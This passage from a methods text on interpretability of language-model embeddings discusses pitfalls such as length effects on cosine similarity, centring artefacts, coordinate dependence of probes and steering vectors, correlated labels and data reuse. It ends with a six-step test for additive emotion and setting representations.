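Longer texts make the problem worse when researchers average a text's token embeddings. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models each token embedding as μ plus independent noise. Averaging n tokens keeps μ but divides r² by n. If r is 1 for single tokens, two unrelated texts have a cosine of 0.50 with one token each, 0.91 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred. So if formal texts are longer than informal ones, formality will seem to make texts similar even if the similarity comes from length.

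Centring removes this effect in the noise model, but perhaps not in practice. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) centred its embeddings and still found that length strongly predicted how close a programming language was to English, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96 in absolute value. Using texts of equal length is better.

Centring also has side effects. If K vectors sum to zero, the sum of all their inner products, including each vector's inner product with itself, is also zero. If the vectors also have equal lengths, the average cosine between different vectors must be −1/(K − 1). For four animal classes that is −1/3, the cosine between the corners of a regular tetrahedron as seen from its centre. With only two classes, the centred means always point in opposite directions, whatever the classes represent.

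Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, withdrew an earlier claim based on the average cosine between ten word categories, because random categories did as well or better. The average had been about −0.10, close to the −0.111 of a regular simplex. This average is nearly fixed in advance, so a test for equal angles has to examine how much the individual cosines vary.

Subtracting the mean also does not remove directions with extreme variance. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, Holmström and colleagues found that two principal components accounted for 98% of the variance, but most information about a text's language was outside them. If the averages in a tag grid were distributed like this, an additive model could explain 98% of their variance and still be wrong about the tag of interest. It therefore helps to report the additive share separately for different directions.

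### What depends on the coordinates

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) classifies measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unaffected. A claim that holds in every coordinate system is stronger than one that holds only in the one the model happened to learn.

| Measurement | Any invertible linear change | Rotation and uniform scaling | Rotation only |
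|---|---|---|---|
| number of dimensions, parallel and equal steps | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| angles between steps, shares of variance | can change | unchanged | unchanged |
| lengths, distances, size of an edit | can change | can change | unchanged |

Additivity belongs in the first row and right angles between tags in the second.

How much an embedding's coordinates can change without affecting the model's output depends on where in the model the embedding is read. Attention compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector by their inner product. In the basic design, one can apply any invertible matrix to all the keys and a matching one to the queries without changing any attention score. The function the model computes therefore does not determine the cosine between two keys. The common rotary method of encoding positions restricts the possible changes, but still allows some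 that alter the cosine. Embeddings between layers allow fewer changes, because most models divide each embedding by a measure of its size before using it. An arbitrary stretch would change the result, but a rotation can leave it unchanged if the weights are rotated too. Because rotations preserve angles, angles between these embeddings are more meaningful than angles between keys.

Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in one trained model are real facts about that model, but argue that anyone who wants to generalise from them should show that they recur when the model is trained again. This is a reasonable demand, though retraining large models is expensive.

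Their paper also explains why comparing a probe with a steering vector can be misleading. Both are lists of d numbers, but a steering vector is a displacement between embeddings, while a probe's weights are a rule for measuring embeddings. Suppose both are (1, 1), so their cosine is 1, and we then multiply the first number of every embedding by 10. The displacement becomes (10, 1), and the probe's weights must become (0.1, 1) to give every text the same score as before. The probe still assigns the displacement a score of 2, but the cosine between them falls to 0.20.

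Yao and colleagues proved that no fixed rule can convert a probe into a displacement consistently under all invertible changes of coordinates. The conversion also requires an inner product and a reason for choosing it. The disagreement over whitening the unembedding vectors is partly about which inner product to use.

Multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the embeddings gives a vector that transforms like a displacement when the coordinates change. For LDA with two tag values, multiplying the weights by the within-class covariance matrix gives exactly the difference between the class means. The result of erasing a direction by ordinary projection also depends on the coordinates. LEACE avoids this by using the covariance of the data to define right angles.

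The size of an edit also matters. According to Yao and colleagues, one popular steering method rescales its vectors so that those for different behaviours have equal length, while another leaves them as they are, so a strength of 2 means different things in the two methods. Comparisons between edits in the same layer should use vectors of equal length.

### Correlated labels

A correlation between two labels can create a tag vector where there is no tag, or hide one that exists. Suppose 80% of formal texts are positive and 80% of informal texts are negative. The last two columns show one coordinate of the embeddings in two hypothetical models.

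| Text | Share of texts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| formal, positive | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| formal, negative | 10% | −1 | −1.6 |
| informal, positive | 10% | 1 | 1.6 |
| informal, negative | 40% | −1 | −0.4 |

Model A encodes only sentiment. Its formal texts have an average sentiment value of 0.6 and its informal ones −0.6, so comparing class means produces a formality vector along the same line as the sentiment vector. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model represents the two tags in a shared subspace.

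Model B encodes formality, because informal texts are always 1.2 higher than formal ones with the same sentiment. But the formal and informal texts both average zero, so logistic regression trained on all the texts would make the same guess for every text, and LEACE would erase nothing. Someone checking for leakage would wrongly conclude that formality was absent.

Giving all four combinations equal weight corrects both mistakes. The formal and informal averages are then both zero in model A, and −0.6 and 0.6 respectively in model B. Testing for leakage separately within each value of the other tag also helps.

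Balancing works only for labels that one has thought of, and word frequency is easy to overlook. In *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models’ Embedding Space*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2023) built a vector for complexity from seven pairs such as *help* and *assist*, and used it to decide which of two expressions is more complex. For words and short phrases, contextual embeddings were right 86.2% of the time when scores were averaged over words. Choosing the expression with the rarer words was right 83.2% of the time, so the complexity vector could be largely a frequency vector. Frequency can't explain the results for whole sentences, where choosing by frequency was right 51.0% of the time and the embeddings were right 76.5% of the time.

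A restricted shuffle can measure how much of an effect comes from a correlated variable, such as token frequency. In 14 language models, Abrahao grouped tokens into ten categories and found that categories that occur more often tend to have average embeddings closer to the overall mean, with an average rank correlation of −0.61. Shuffling the category labels only among tokens of similar frequency weakened the correlation to −0.44. Roughly 70% of the effect therefore remained when the categories carried no information beyond token frequency. An unrestricted shuffle would also have removed the relation with frequency, making the whole effect look like a property of the categories.

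### Using the same data twice

Reused data can hide leakage, as with LEACE, and can also make unrelated tags look related. Suppose we estimate a formality vector by subtracting the average embedding of informal positive texts from that of formal positive texts, and a sentiment vector by subtracting the average of formal negative texts from that of formal positive texts. Both estimates contain the formal positive average. If all the averages were independent noise of equal size, the two vectors would have a cosine of about 0.5. If both vectors instead use all four combinations of formality and sentiment, with equally many texts in each, the shared noise cancels on average. Estimating the two vectors from separate texts also avoids the problem.

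Searching many places for the best result is another form of reuse. Robbani examined 1,089 places in Mistral-7B, including 1,024 attention heads. When the group labels were shuffled, the best head's correlation with the survey exceeded a threshold in 5% of cases, and that threshold ranged from 0.34 to 0.46 depending on the type of group. A correlation of 0.4, which might be impressive for a head chosen in advance, can therefore arise by chance in the best of a thousand heads.

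To correct for this, Robbani chose the head using three prompts and scored it on the fourth. Robbani also chose the head using half the groups and scored it on the other half. For groups defined by age and party, the correlation fell from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63. For race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32.

Clustering can be circular in the same way. An algorithm that looks for compact groups will naturally find groups more compact than random ones, so even a large difference is not strong evidence of categories by itself. Abrahao found that the variance within groups was hundreds of times larger under random assignment than under clustering. Artificial clouds of points with the same covariance but no categories reached 57% to 92% of the real ratios. This baseline is strict, because real categories also influence the covariance, but it leaves a much smaller effect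 to explain.

### A test for two tag sets

Suppose researchers claim that the middle layer of a language model represents a narrator's emotion and a story's setting additively, each in its own subspace. The emotions are joy, anger, fear, sadness and pride, and the settings are a kitchen, a hospital, an airport, a school and a farm, which gives 25 combinations. The researchers fix the layer and read the embedding at the final full stop.

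For each combination of emotion and setting, they collect 300 short texts of equal length that name neither. A text for anger at an airport could be "They changed the gate again and I could have screamed." They divide the texts into three equal parts, each by different writers, and use one to estimate the tag vectors, one to train probes and one for testing. They can then test the claim in six steps.

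1. **Wording.** Train a classifier on word counts from the first two parts and apply it to the third. A constant guess is right 20% of the time. If word counts predict the tags as well as the embeddings do, the probe's success is no evidence of anything beyond vocabulary.

2. **Readability and confinement.** Use LEACE to find a subspace of at most four dimensions for each tag set, then train new probes inside and outside it. Repeat the analysis with shuffled labels. The tag isn't readable if the probe inside the subspace does no better than with shuffled labels. The claim of confinement fails if a probe on the rest of the embedding scores well above 20%, either overall or within a single setting. Slight leakage is normal with new texts.

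3. **Additive share.** Average the embeddings for each combination and decompose the grid, using two halves of the texts to correct for noise. Chance gives 33% on a 5×5 grid. A share within the range of shuffled grids would count against additivity. If 100 copies of the model with random layers but the original token vectors reach the same share, the additivity may be real, but it is no evidence that the trained layers contribute to it. The researchers should also whiten the embeddings and repeat the calculation, since a high share in only one coordinate system may come from a few directions with large variance.

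4. **Held-out combinations.** Leave out one combination at a time, as Guo and colleagues did, and predict its average from the other 24. Use texts by new writers for the combination left out. The fair comparison is with the average of the texts that share its emotion, and with the average of those that share its setting. If adding both tag vectors predicts no better than the better of these two averages, the sum has failed. The difference between two halves of the same combination's texts shows how small the error could be.

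5. **Single edits.** In new texts, subtract the vector for the current emotion, add the one for another, and ask the model how the narrator feels and where the story takes place. Compare the effect with that of random vectors of equal norm. Random directions may mostly miss anything the model uses, so a harder comparison uses vectors estimated from shuffled labels and scaled to the same norm. If these change the reported emotion as often, the emotion vector has no special role. If the real edit also changes the setting, the two tags aren't separate in the model's computation.

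6. **Double edits.** Change the emotion and the setting together in the same layer, at several strengths fixed in advance. If the tags add in their effect on the output, the change in the log-odds of each answer should equal the sum of the changes from the two single edits. A clear deviation would count against additive use. It would not overturn a success in the fourth step, which concerns only the embeddings in one layer.
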